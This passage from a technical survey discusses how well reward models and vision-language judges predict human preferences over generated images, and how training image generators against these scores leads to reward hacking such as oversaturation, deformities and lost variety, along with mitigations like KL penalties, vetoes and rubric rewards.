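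Outsiders are also at a disadvantage when the right answer is the choice of the user who wrote the prompt. Wu, Sun and colleagues tested their first Human Preference Score on 5,000 choices by Discord users. It picked the user's chosen image 43.5% of the time, slightly more often than outsiders guessing the user's choice, who were right 42.0% of the time. The model could therefore replace a stranger who guesses what the user wants, but not the user.

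### Ranking generators

Xu and colleagues picked the best of ten images from each of six image generators on 100 prompts from real users, and then ranked the generators by their own judgment. Ranking by average ImageReward score gave the same order. CLIP's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.60 with theirs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For FID, which compares generated images statistically with real ones, the correlation was 0.09.

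However, the scores did not reflect how close the generators were in the human ranking. Stable Diffusion 1.4 won 362 comparisons and Versatile Diffusion won 340, but their average ImageReward scores were 0.13 and −0.25. That gap is larger than the gap between any two of the top four generators.

Kirstain and colleagues ran a harder test and got a much weaker result. They took 14,000 choices by Pick-a-Pic users, covering four generators at a total of 45 settings that differed mostly in guidance weight. From these choices they calculated an Elo rating for each setting, the way chess players are rated from their wins and losses. They then repeated the calculation with each reward model's choices in place of the users'. The correlation between the model's ratings and the users' was 0.79 for PickScore, 0.67 for the first Human Preference Score, 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP. ImageReward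 could tell six different generators apart but was much worse at comparing versions of the same one. PickScore had an advantage because it was trained on choices by users of the same app.

In a separate experiment with nine settings, Kirstain and colleagues found that FID ranked the generators in nearly the opposite order to human raters, with a correlation of −0.90, compared with 0.92 for PickScore. They suspect the guidance weight is the cause. A higher weight makes images more vivid, which people tend to like, but also less similar to ordinary photographs, which FID penalises.

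Ma and colleagues repeated the test with more recent generators, including FLUX.1-dev and Kolors. HPSv3's ranking of the generators had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward. By another measure, HPSv3 ordered about 91% of pairs of generators as people did. HPSv2 could no longer separate some of the better generators and gave Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev the same score.

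Reward models can thus replace people in ranking generators that clearly differ in quality. Developers more often want to know whether a new version is slightly better than the last, and there is much weaker evidence that reward models can tell them this reliably.

### Picking one image from many

Kirstain and colleagues also generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts by combining five starting noises with 20 ways of extending the prompt, such as adding "award-winning". People then compared the image with the highest PickScore with images chosen in other ways.

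| PickScore's choice against | Share of comparisons PickScore won |
|---|---|
| A random image from the unchanged prompt | 71.4% |
| A random image from an extended prompt | 82.0% |
| The aesthetic predictor's choice | 85.1% |
| CLIP's choice | 71.3% |

Images picked by the aesthetic predictor lost to images picked by PickScore about as often as random images from extended prompts did. The aesthetic predictor did not accurately predict which images these users preferred, so picking its top-scoring image out of 100 seems to have gained nothing.

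Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 9, 25 or 64 images per prompt. People preferred ImageReward's selections to random ones in 77.1% of comparisons and to CLIP's in 69.3%.

A reward model can beat a random choice, though, without reliably finding the image a person would have picked. In another test by Xu and colleagues, with eight images for each of 371 prompts, ImageReward ranked people's favourite image first 39.6% of the time, compared with 27.2% for CLIP. It ranked the favourite among its top four 90.8% of the time. On these figures, the model is more useful for narrowing eight images to four for a person to choose from than for making the final choice.

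Ma and colleagues used a reward model to select the best image in a batch, partly covered that image with noise, generated a new batch from it and selected again. After four rounds, people preferred the images selected with HPSv3 to those selected with ImageReward in 87% of comparisons. When the researchers used PickScore, the images became oversaturated and no longer matched the prompt properly.

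### Images from newer generators

The older reward models learned from images that look dated now. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these models judge newer images. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs of images from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Three professional annotators judged each pair without knowing which generator made the images.

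| Judge | Kind of model | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No preference training | 51.0 |
| ImageReward | Reward model | 54.0 |
| HPSv2 | Reward model | 54.7 |
| PickScore | Reward model | 58.6 |
| UnifiedReward | Reward model | 59.8 |
| HPSv3 | Reward model | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o | Vision-language judge | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Vision-language judge | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | Vision-language judge | 70.5 |
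| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Vision-language judge | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Vision-language judge | 74.4 |

ImageReward and HPSv2 are only a few points better than guessing. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because several of the reward models were trained on images from generators of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era. Results on the HPSv3 test support this explanation. That test includes newer generators than HPSv2's test, and HPSv2 and PickScore both drop to about 65% on it. HPSv3, which was trained on images from newer generators, reaches 76.9%, but it drops to 60.2% on the still newer images of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*.

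Hu and colleagues also made the test hard on purpose. They first showed every pair to nine vision-language judges in both orders and discarded the pair if at least 90% of the 18 answers were the same. They also dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. About half of the annotated pairs remained, and on these the annotators agreed 95.3% of the time.

One filter removes pairs that are easy for machines and the other removes pairs that are hard for people, so both widen the gap between people and machines. The 95.3% is not comparable with the 65% to 78% in the older collections, which kept disputed pairs. Some judges in the table, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also used in the filtering. This may have put them at a slight disadvantage against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not used.

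Accuracy also depends on whether the same generator made both images. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 79.7% when the images came from different generators and 70.4% when they came from the same one. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy was 71.0% and 59.1%, respectively. The same-generator figures matter more for training, which mostly compares images from one generator.

How often judges agree with people also depends on the prompts. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) gives separate results for each source of prompts. Agreement was lowest on WISE, a set of prompts that require general knowledge, where it ranged from 47% to 66% depending on the judge.

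Hu and colleagues also checked whether judges that are more accurate on these pairs are better at picking the best of eight images. They had seven vision-language judges choose among the images in a knockout tournament. The more accurate judges chose better images, with a correlation above 0.8. When GPT-5 chose among images from the generator FLUX, FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench, a test of complex prompts, rose from 73% to 79%. That test is scored automatically, so the experiment does not show how much people would have liked the chosen images.

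### Vision-language models as annotators

Since general vision-language models do best on new images, developers can also use them to label the training data. *VisionPrefer* (2024), an early attempt, had a multimodal language model judge images for faithfulness to the prompt, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness. A reward model trained on these labels predicted human preferences about as well as human annotators did. As with PickScore, the human benchmark is how well one person guesses another's choice.

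UnifiedReward also starts from a vision-language model, but its developers trained it on preferences for several tasks, including judging images, videos and written answers about pictures. It scores 59.8% on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, compared with 50.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it is based on. Preference training helps a small model, but Qwen3-VL-32B scores higher still with only written instructions.

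A vision-language judge can compare two images directly or grade each one separately. Separate grades are more convenient for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every image, but they produce many ties. Kao and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right image in 59.4% of pairs when it saw both, but gave the right image a higher grade in only 26.5% when it graded them separately. Counting each tie as half a point raises the second figure to 58.0%, which means that about 63% of the pairs were tied. The model was right in about 72% of the remaining pairs, so the 26.5% figure was low mainly because the grades were too coarse to separate the images, rather than because they were wrong.

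*AutoRubric-T2I* makes them finer by asking many specific questions. Kao and colleagues start with 256 pairs that people have compared. For each pair, a vision-language model explains why people might have preferred the winner and turns the explanation into rules that could apply to other images. A judge then checks every image against every rule, and the score is a weighted sum:

$$S(x,c)=\sum_j w_j\,P(\text{yes}\mid \text{rule}_j,\,x,\,c)$$

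Here $P(\text{yes})$ is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether image $x$, made from prompt $c$, satisfies the rule. The weights come from the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on their total size:

$$L=\lambda\sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_{i}\log\sigma\big(S(x_w^i,c^i)-S(x_l^i,c^i)\big)$$

The penalty pushes the weights of useless or redundant rules to zero, and the program deletes those rules. It then finds pairs that the remaining rules still rank wrongly, has the vision-language model suggest missing rules, and repeats the process with them included. The program keeps only rules with positive weights, because negative weights would let an image lose points for satisfying a rule and also gave less accurate results.

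With these rules, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.5% on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* when grading images separately, higher than when it compared them directly. Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 64.1% to 67.7%, but Gemini 3 Flash only from 70.8% to 71.4%, so the rules apparently help a strong judge less. On HPSv3's own test, Qwen3-VL-8B with the rules scored 63.9%, about 10 points below HPSv3. HPSv3's training on over a million comparisons thus still gives it an advantage on images like those in its training data, but not on newer ones.

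*AutoRubric-T2I* applies the same rules to every prompt. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write new criteria for each prompt, weight them, and score both images from 0 to 4 on each one. For the prompt about twenty cream pitchers, it might give the count a weight of 0.6 and the appearance 0.4. An attractive picture of twelve pitchers that scores 1 for count and 4 for appearance would get 2.2. A smeared picture of twenty that scores 4 and 1 would win with 2.8. Different weights could reverse the result, but a developer can at least see which scores and weights produced it.

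Kan and colleagues took the training examples from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the human choice and wrote criteria that led to it. The criteria may therefore be plausible justifications rather than the raters' actual reasons. The 9-billion-parameter version of *RubricRM* scored 72.0% on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the model is practically level with GPT-5 and with Gemini 3 Flash using the learned rules.

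A vision-language judge's choice between two images can depend on which one comes first, a problem that reward models avoid by scoring one image at a time. Hu and colleagues therefore show each pair in both orders and count both answers, so a judge that always picks the first image scores 50%. A judge could score 70% by being right about 60% of pairs in both orders, wrong about 20% in both orders, and choosing whichever image comes first in the remaining 20%. Developers who show each pair only once would get arbitrary labels for that last group. If they use both orders, they can treat those pairs as ties or leave them out. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the same precaution for a test of 365 pairs in which one image has objects in the wrong places.

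Asking the same judge repeatedly does little to correct its other errors. When Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine answers from each judge, the GPT and Gemini models they tested improved by only about 1 percentage point on average across the benchmark's four kinds of task, and Qwen3-VL did not improve at all. A majority of nine would remove many random errors, so the judges evidently make the same mistakes each time. Those mistakes would also remain in a large set of machine-made labels. In the benchmark's reasoning tasks, for example, GPT-5 agreed with people on 88.2% of mixed pairs when they preferred the answer with images, but on only 38.9% when they preferred the one with text alone.

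### From predicting choices to guiding training

All these tests use images that were not made to raise the reward model's score. Training a generator to raise that score gives the reward model different images to score, including more of the kinds it overrates.

Suppose a reward model gives nearly all images the same, correct score but overrates one in 1,000 by 5 points. Only about 0.2% of random pairs would contain an overrated image, so the error would hardly affect accuracy on pairs. But if the reward model were used to pick one of 100 images, it would pick an overrated one about 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can increase their share further, because its optimal solution multiplies the probability of these images by $e^{5/\beta}$ relative to the others. They would make up 13% of the generator's output with $\beta=1$ and 96% with $\beta=0.5$, although the reward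 model's accuracy on the original test pairs would not have changed.

More and newer votes make such errors rarer but cannot eliminate them. Even with the 5 million Arena votes, Ban and colleagues added a separate penalty to their training reward to suppress reward hacking they had observed.

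## What goes wrong when an image model is trained to please a reward model

Reward hacking happens because training selects for the reward model's mistakes along with its correct judgements. The score of an image can be split into two parts:

$$r(x,c) = q(x,c) + e(x,c)$$

The reward model's score is $q + e$, where $q is how good people would find the image and $e$ is the reward model's error. Training uses only the sum, so it favours overrated images as readily as good ones.

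Suppose quality and error vary independently among a generator's images, each normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. The optimal solution under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ raises average quality by $\sigma_q^2/\beta$ and average error by $\sigma_e^2/\beta$. If the standard deviations are equal, half of the gain in score is a gain in quality, however weak the penalty. Errors of this kind waste effort but do not make the images worse.

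Training on a reward model's score makes images worse when a change that raises the score also lowers their quality. People comparing ordinary pictures often choose the more colourful one, so a reward model learns that more colour is better. Few of the pictures it learned from have absurdly strong colours, so it has little evidence of when colour becomes too strong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high score goes with quality, but further training produces outputs unlike those the reward model has seen, and its scores for them are unreliable.

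### The forms it takes in images

The kind of damage depends on the reward. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. Janus-Pro builds an image piece by piece instead of removing noise, but developers train it with the same reward models. With the Human Preference Score, the images became vivid and then oversaturated, and matched their prompts less well. With an object detector as the reward, the generator drew plain scenes with the requested object in the middle, and beauty scores fell.

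Deformed objects appeared with every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues then tested the reward models on 202 pairs in which people had marked one image as free of such faults and the other as faulty. The Human Preference Score was higher for the clean image in 108 pairs, little better than guessing. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 133 pairs and tied in 7, while a widely used aesthetic predictor favored it in only 84. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because it can detect a racket even when the racket is bent.

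Ignored instructions are harder to notice because the picture can look better than before. When Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on their Arena preference score alone, it added generic decoration and left out things requested in the prompt. An AI judge rated the images at least as attractive as the original model's but less faithful to the prompt, and their faithfulness kept falling during training.

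The researchers examined 205 failures of a model trained with additional rewards and found two further faults. One was stray text, such as garbled letters on a napkin when the prompt asked for no writing. The other was a drift towards photorealism. When asked for a picture in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, the tuned model produced something close to a photograph, while the original model kept the storybook style. Photorealism is a fault only when the prompt asks for something else, so a score that generally favours it will often be right.

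Training an image model to score well on a reward model can make its images for the same prompt more alike. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write requested text correctly. Their measure of how much the images for one prompt differ fell from 21.8 to 18.2, and it fell to 15.6 when they trained on GenEval instead. A reward model that scores one image at a time can't detect this loss of variety, so it gives each of 24 near-copies of a good picture a high score.

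### The Arena study

Ban and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to prevent these faults in current generators. They tuned FLUX.2-dev, which has 32 billion parameters, and Ideogram 4, the highest-ranked open model on the Arena leaderboard in September 2026. They trained both on 10,000 prompts from Arena users with DiffusionNFT, the method that trains on finished images and their scores. Each training step used 48 prompts, with 24 images for each.

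To measure progress, they had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the tuned model's images with the original's on 1,000 other prompts, showing each pair in both orders. A win rate of 50% means no difference. They saved five versions during each training run and reported the one with the highest win rate.

Training FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone produced no clear improvement. Even with the Arena score, Gemini's win rate was 50.7% (95% interval: 48.0% to 53.3%).

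The researchers therefore added rubric rewards. To measure faithfulness to the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro turned each prompt into an average of 18 yes-or-no questions. A prompt for twenty cream pitchers might lead to "Are there pitchers in the image?" and "Are there exactly twenty?" If the answer to the first was no, the second automatically counted as no. A smaller vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, answered the questions during training, and the reward was the share of yes answers.

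Rewarding faithfulness alone is not enough either. A model trained only on the faithfulness questions won 36.6% of comparisons, because its images lost detail and often the requested style. Combining faithfulness with the preference score worked much better but encouraged clutter, since extra objects make it easier for the judge to answer yes. When one prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the model also drew a solid wooden horse on the table.

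A second set of questions covers what should not be in the image, such as unrequested objects or scenery behind a logo that should have a plain background. These constraints suit prompts that leave little room for additions, such as "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background", better than open-ended ones such as "cat in red moccasins". Another language model labelled 3,140 of the 10,000 prompts as strict, and the constraint reward applies only to those. In a check on 400 prompts, people agreed with the model's labels 89.5% of the time.

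Because the three rewards have different scales, the researchers standardise each one by subtracting its batch average and dividing by its standard deviation, then add them with equal weights. The table gives percentage win rates over the original FLUX.2-dev, including those from a second judge, GPT-5.4.

| Rewards used in training | Gemini, Arena score | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena score | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
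|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| The same, with constraints on every prompt | 60.5 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 49.9 |
| The same, with constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| The same, with a veto for known exploits | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

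When GPT-5.4 is the judge, the constraints bring almost no benefit with the Arena score, but under both judges, adding the faithfulness reward beats training on preference alone.

Training on preference alone did much more damage to Ideogram 4. Its win rate was 26.6% with the Arena score and 33.4% with PickScore. Like every Ideogram run, these also included a reward for rendering text correctly, because training otherwise harmed the model's text. With faithfulness and constraints, the win rates rose to 55.3% and 53.7%. Ideogram 4 started as the stronger model, so it may have had less real quality to gain and more to lose.

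### Why a veto beat a bonus

After finding the stray text and the drift towards photographs, Ban and colleagues wrote a detector for each. The text detector uses the vision-language model to check whether an image contains garbled or repeated writing. The photograph detector compares the image with one the original model made from the same prompt to determine which is more photorealistic. It runs only when the prompt specifies a style other than photography.

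The obvious way to use a detector is to give clean images a bonus. The researchers instead let it cancel any preference reward that the faulty image would have earned:

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},\,0)$$

Here $z_{\text{pref}}$ is the standardised preference score, and $v$ is 1 if any relevant detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. When $v = 1$, a positive score becomes zero and a negative one stays unchanged. The faithfulness and constraint rewards are unaffected.

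Suppose the prompt asks for a storybook illustration of twenty pitchers, and the generator makes three pictures. The first ignores the storybook style but gets the highest preference score because it looks so polished.

| Picture | Preference score | With a bonus of 1 for clean images | With the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished photograph | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Good illustration | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
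| Dull illustration | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

With the bonus, the photograph still comes first, and the dull illustration earns a positive score just for avoiding the fault. A larger bonus would put the good illustration first but would also give the dull one more credit. With the veto, the good illustration wins and the dull one gains nothing. Ban and colleagues explain their choice in a similar way, saying that a bonus becomes another target the generator can learn to satisfy without making better pictures.

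With the Arena score, the win rate was 63.5% for the veto and 52.6% for the bonus. With PickScore, it was 57.1% for the veto and 41.9% for the bonus. The veto did not raise the overall win rate, since training without detectors had given 64.2% with the Arena score and 58.1% with PickScore. But it changed the reasons for winning, as clean text accounted for 9% of the model's wins with the veto and 3% without it.

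The two models also often failed on different prompts. The one trained without detectors clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the one with the veto on 234, but only 92 prompts were common to both groups. The researchers averaged the two models' LoRA weights, which required no further training, and the resulting model did better than either.

The detectors should also run only on prompts where the fault they detect is relevant. When the researchers ran them on every prompt, the win rate with the Arena score fell from 63.5% to 55.9%.

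### What human voters preferred

All of these win rates come from AI judges. Gemini's judgments on the same 1,000 prompts also determined which saved version was reported, so its win rates are probably slightly too high. The human evidence comes from Arena's live leaderboard.

The original FLUX.2-dev had a rating of 1,133 there. The version trained with faithfulness and constraints reached 1,190, and the averaged version 1,202. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 69 points corresponds to a win rate of

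$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-69/400}} \approx 0.60$$

The ratings have margins of 13 and 14 points. If these are 95% intervals, the true win rate is probably between 57% and 62%. This lies between GPT-5.4's figure of 57.2% and Gemini's 66.0%, although the ratings come from comparisons with many other models, not only the original. Ideogram 4 improved from 1,204 to 1,224, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

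People therefore preferred the tuned models. But Ban and colleagues did not put the models trained on preference alone on the leaderboard, so the evidence that this kind of training fails comes entirely from AI judges. The evidence that the veto works better than the bonus also comes only from AI judges. The researchers ran each training recipe with only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

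Arena is also unusual in that its users supplied the votes for the reward model, the prompts for training and the final ratings, so the gains may be smaller for people who want different things from an image generator. On 791 generally simpler prompts from *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Gemini still chose the averaged model, but in 60.1% of comparisons instead of 66.0%. Adding the constraint reward to preference and faithfulness raised the win rate there only from 55.6% to 56.3%.

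### Faults in the score

The most direct explanation is that the reward model has learned the wrong thing from its data. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, tested this on inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. For each picture, they generated 16 candidates and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. They then trained on these pairs with DPO, changing only the reward model between runs.

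The model trained on HPSv2's choices drew brighter, busier and more colourful images than the one trained on PickScore's. When the model being trained was BrushNet, an inpainting model, GPT-4 rated the vividness of the colours at 81.3 out of 100 for the HPSv2 version and 70.6 for the PickScore version. The researchers also had GPT-4 grade 1,000 pairs of images from each reward model's training data. The winning images scored about 4 points higher for colour than the losing ones in HPSv2's data, but there was practically no difference in PickScore's.

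This explains why HPSv2 favours strong colours. It explains less well why PickScore would favour muted ones, as Yuan and colleagues believe, because a reward model trained on data without a difference in colour should favour neither. Images from generators trained with PickScore may look muted only in comparison with those from generators trained with HPSv2.

The harm from HPSv2's bias toward vibrant images depends on the generator. BrushNet's images were already vibrant, and training with HPSv2 made them too vibrant, while the plainer FLUX.1 Fill improved with the same reward model. As the researchers trained on more of HPSv2's choices, scores from four reward models, including PickScore and ImageReward, kept rising, but GPT-4's grades eventually fell. Reward models evidently share some faults, so a rising score on a second reward model is weak evidence that the images are better.

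Some faults may be much narrower than a bias toward bright colours. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* describes training a generator directly with the reward model's gradient.

This 2026 paper reports that the HPSv2.1 score often rises while other scores and the visible quality of the images get worse. The remedy is to smooth the reward model, so that small changes to the image or to the reward model's weights affect the score less. With the smoothed model, all the scores improved, so part of the original HPSv2.1 gain probably came from tiny changes to the image that happened to score highly.

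In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that inaccurate reward models are the most vulnerable. When they trained a generator on CLIP alone, its CLIP score rose by 7.3% over 400 steps, while two human-preference scores fell by 2.8% and 4.4%.

They also point out that the highest attainable score differs between prompts, which training usually ignores. They analyse methods that minimise the gap between an image's score and one fixed target. Because the target is a constant, it has no effect on the gradient. Training may therefore keep trying to raise the score on prompts where the images are already as good as they can get, and where only errors in the reward model can raise it further.

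### Small differences made large

Another explanation is that GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which can turn tiny score differences into full-sized updates. In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame this step for much of the reward hacking in image models.

They trained FLUX.1-dev on a mixture of HPSv2.1 and CLIP with DanceGRPO, a method similar to Flow-GRPO. Its score on GenEval fell from 66% to 54%. They then replaced the group's standard deviation with that of the whole batch and also changed the advantage to

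$$A_i = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_i)\,|\Delta_i|^{1+\gamma}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between an image's score and its group's average. With $\gamma=1$, a difference ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, so small differences have little influence. This version scored 67%. Counting still suffered, falling from 74% to 64%, though that was better than the 52% with DanceGRPO.

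The experiment changed two things at once, and DanceGRPO did not do harm everywhere. With the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, it raised the GenEval score from 42% to 51%. A cleaner test by He and colleagues removed only the division by the standard deviation. In their text-writing experiment, the generator's HPSv3 score fell during training from 9.70 to 8.11 with the division and to 8.32 without it. Removing the division also avoided about half of the loss in the aesthetic score. Amplified differences thus seem to make reward hacking worse without being its main cause.

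### Drift away from natural images

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, attribute the problem to the generator. Their premise is that natural images occupy a tiny region, called a manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A model trained only on real images learns to generate images within that region.

In theory, preference training should not lead the model to produce images that the reference model never could. The best solution to the KL-penalised problem multiplies the reference model's probability for each image by a positive number, so a probability of zero stays zero. In practice, training changes the direction in which the network moves the noise, and the DPO loss does not ensure that the result is a natural image. Han and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small training step will move an image off the manifold of natural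 images if any part of the movement is perpendicular to the manifold. Pushing the model away from rejected images can easily cause such movement, because most images that differ from a bad one are not good either.

In a demonstration with points in a simple artificial space, ordinary DPO moved the points towards the preferred region but also off the manifold. It scored 0.629 on a measure that required points to be both in the preferred region and on the manifold. Adding a term that keeps the model close to the preferred examples raised the score to 0.899. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the same change improved text rendering by 47.5% and the average of four measures by 16.0%.

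The theorem shows that drift occurs under a certain condition, but not that every update meets that condition. Real generators also have no sharp boundary between images they can and cannot make. Still, the account helps explain why some reward hacking goes unnoticed. A reward for correct spelling depends only on the text in the picture, so damage to the rest is soon obvious. PickScore rates the whole picture, and Han and colleagues argue that a model trained on it can drift while its images still look fine.

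These explanations are compatible. A faulty score pushes the model in the wrong direction, dividing by a small standard deviation makes that push too strong, and nothing in the loss keeps the model to the kinds of images on which the score was reliable.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty is the standard defence, but it slows learning. He and colleagues measured this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using either GenEval or correct text as the reward. None of the trained versions in the table divides by the group's standard deviation.

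| Training | GenEval reward | HPSv3 | Variety | Text reward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 9.70 | 21.8 | 58% | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 94% | 6.91 | 15.9 | 92% | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| KL penalty on all images | 81% | 10.17 | 21.7 | 86% | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO | 95% | 9.27 | 25.0 | 92% | 9.75 | 21.6 |

With the ordinary penalty, the model kept the quality and variety of its images but learned the task less well in the same number of steps. GARDO applies a stronger penalty only to the most suspicious images, about 10% of each batch. It identifies them by comparing an image's rank on the training reward with its average rank on two other scorers, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. If an image beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the others, the gap is $0.90-0.25=0.65$, and the penalty applies.

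GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the generator, so the penalty does not preserve the generator's original weaknesses. When an image scores above average, GARDO multiplies its advantage by its distance from the most similar image in the group, which rewards variety.

A KL penalty keeps an image model close to its reference model, which can limit how well it learns to count. He et al. trained a model on prompts for one to nine objects and then tested it on prompts for ten. The original model produced the right number 1% of the time. Training with a strong KL penalty raised this to only 9%, compared with 28% without a penalty and 38% with GARDO.

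GARDO works only if the other scorers do not share the training reward's faults. That assumption is reasonable when the reward checks spelling or counts objects, as it did here. If the reward is a preference model, GARDO could miss many of the images that need a penalty, because Yuan and colleagues found that such models have similar preferences.

Early stopping is simpler, but someone has to recognise when the images start to deteriorate, and the reward used for training can't show it. It also can't help if the damage starts at once. Ban and colleagues effectively used early stopping, since they reported the best of five saved versions, and they also used a weak KL penalty. The model trained on PickScore alone was still below 50% from the first saved version onwards, with Gemini as the judge.

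Ba and colleagues automate the decision with a vision-language model. They show it examples of the early damage each reward model causes, and it checks for similar signs during training. When it finds them, the program drops the responsible reward model and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

### More rewards and newer ones

Combining rewards helps when they detect different faults. Hong and colleagues found that using the Human Preference Score and an object detector together gave steadier improvement than either alone, but colours were still too strong and objects still deformed. Yuan and colleagues averaged the rankings of nine reward models, which reduced the bias towards bright or muted images. They later found that reward hacking still occurred, so they had to adjust the method.

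Combining more rewards can also make a model worse. Ban and colleagues tried the recipe released with DiffusionNFT, which combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP and adds object and text rewards at some stages. The tuned FLUX.2-dev won 29.0% of comparisons with the original when Gemini was the judge, and 39.6% when GPT-5.4 was. The rubric rewards did better with fewer preference scores, apparently because they covered qualities the preference scores had missed.

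Averages can hide such failures because a large gain on one reward can offset losses on the others. Ba and colleagues therefore count how many images score higher than the original model's on every reward. With their method, 48.0% of images did so on two rewards but only 17.1% on four, even though people preferred the tuned images in nearly 80% of comparisons.

Updating the reward during training means finding the flaws that the generator has learned to produce without being penalized, then changing the reward so that it penalizes them. Hong and colleagues did this with about 200 images, some clean and some deformed. They left the weights of a vision-language model unchanged and used software to rewrite its instructions until it could tell the two kinds apart. The model then scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs.

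Adding this reward raised the realism of the bigger version of Janus-Pro, as graded by GPT-4o, from 0.47 to 0.66. Training on the Human Preference Score had lowered it from the original model's 0.55. The extra reward reduced the grade for beauty from 0.65 to 0.58, but that was still above the original model's 0.55.

The detectors in the Arena study follow the same pattern. Both methods are limited because someone has to notice a fault before the reward can penalise it, and the next round of training may produce a new one. Wang and colleagues warn that a generator and its evaluator can also adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots.

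### Fresh human labels

New human judgements of the tuned model's images would address the problem more directly, because they would cover the kinds of image on which the old reward model is unreliable. None of the reward-hacking experiments described here involved retraining a preference model on such judgements. The Arena votes were all cast before the image model was tuned, so they could not cover the faults that tuning produced.

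The closest evidence comes from D3PO and the wine-glass experiment, which skip the reward model and collect new judgements in every round. The wine-glass training worked only after the raters had an ordered list of what to check, so new judgements may also need explicit criteria, as the rubric rewards do.

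## Whose taste a reward model represents

Even careful raters can want different pictures, yet a reward model gives each image a single score.

### A 60–40 split

Suppose half of a generator's images for a prompt about cream pitchers are glossy photographs and half are loose watercolours, all equally well made. Six in ten people prefer the photographs and four in ten the watercolours. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when photographs score $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, higher than watercolours, a small gap that accurately reflects the votes.

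Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best solution turns the gap into a ratio:

$$\frac{p(\text{photograph})}{p(\text{watercolour})} = e^{0.41/\beta} \approx 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

| $\beta$ | Share of photographs | Chance of at least one watercolour in four images |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 94% |
| 1 | 60% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 7% |

With no penalty, a generator maximises its reward by producing photographs every time. DPO has the same tendency because its loss comes from the same formula. In a group of two photographs and two watercolours, GRPO gives each photograph an advantage of +1 and each watercolour −1, whether the votes split 60–40 or 95–5.

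Unlike the loss of variety from over-training, this would happen even with a perfectly accurate reward model. If each user gets one image, drawing only photographs pleases 60% of them, while drawing 60% photographs and 40% watercolours pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Drawing only the majority style therefore pleases more people on average, but it fails to please the same 40% every time. The votes also do not record how strong each preference is, so a mild preference for photographs counts as much as a strong one for watercolours.

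### Taste or carelessness

Careless answers can produce the same votes. If everyone preferred photographs but four answers in five were random clicks, photographs would win 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. A generator that made only photographs would then suit everyone.

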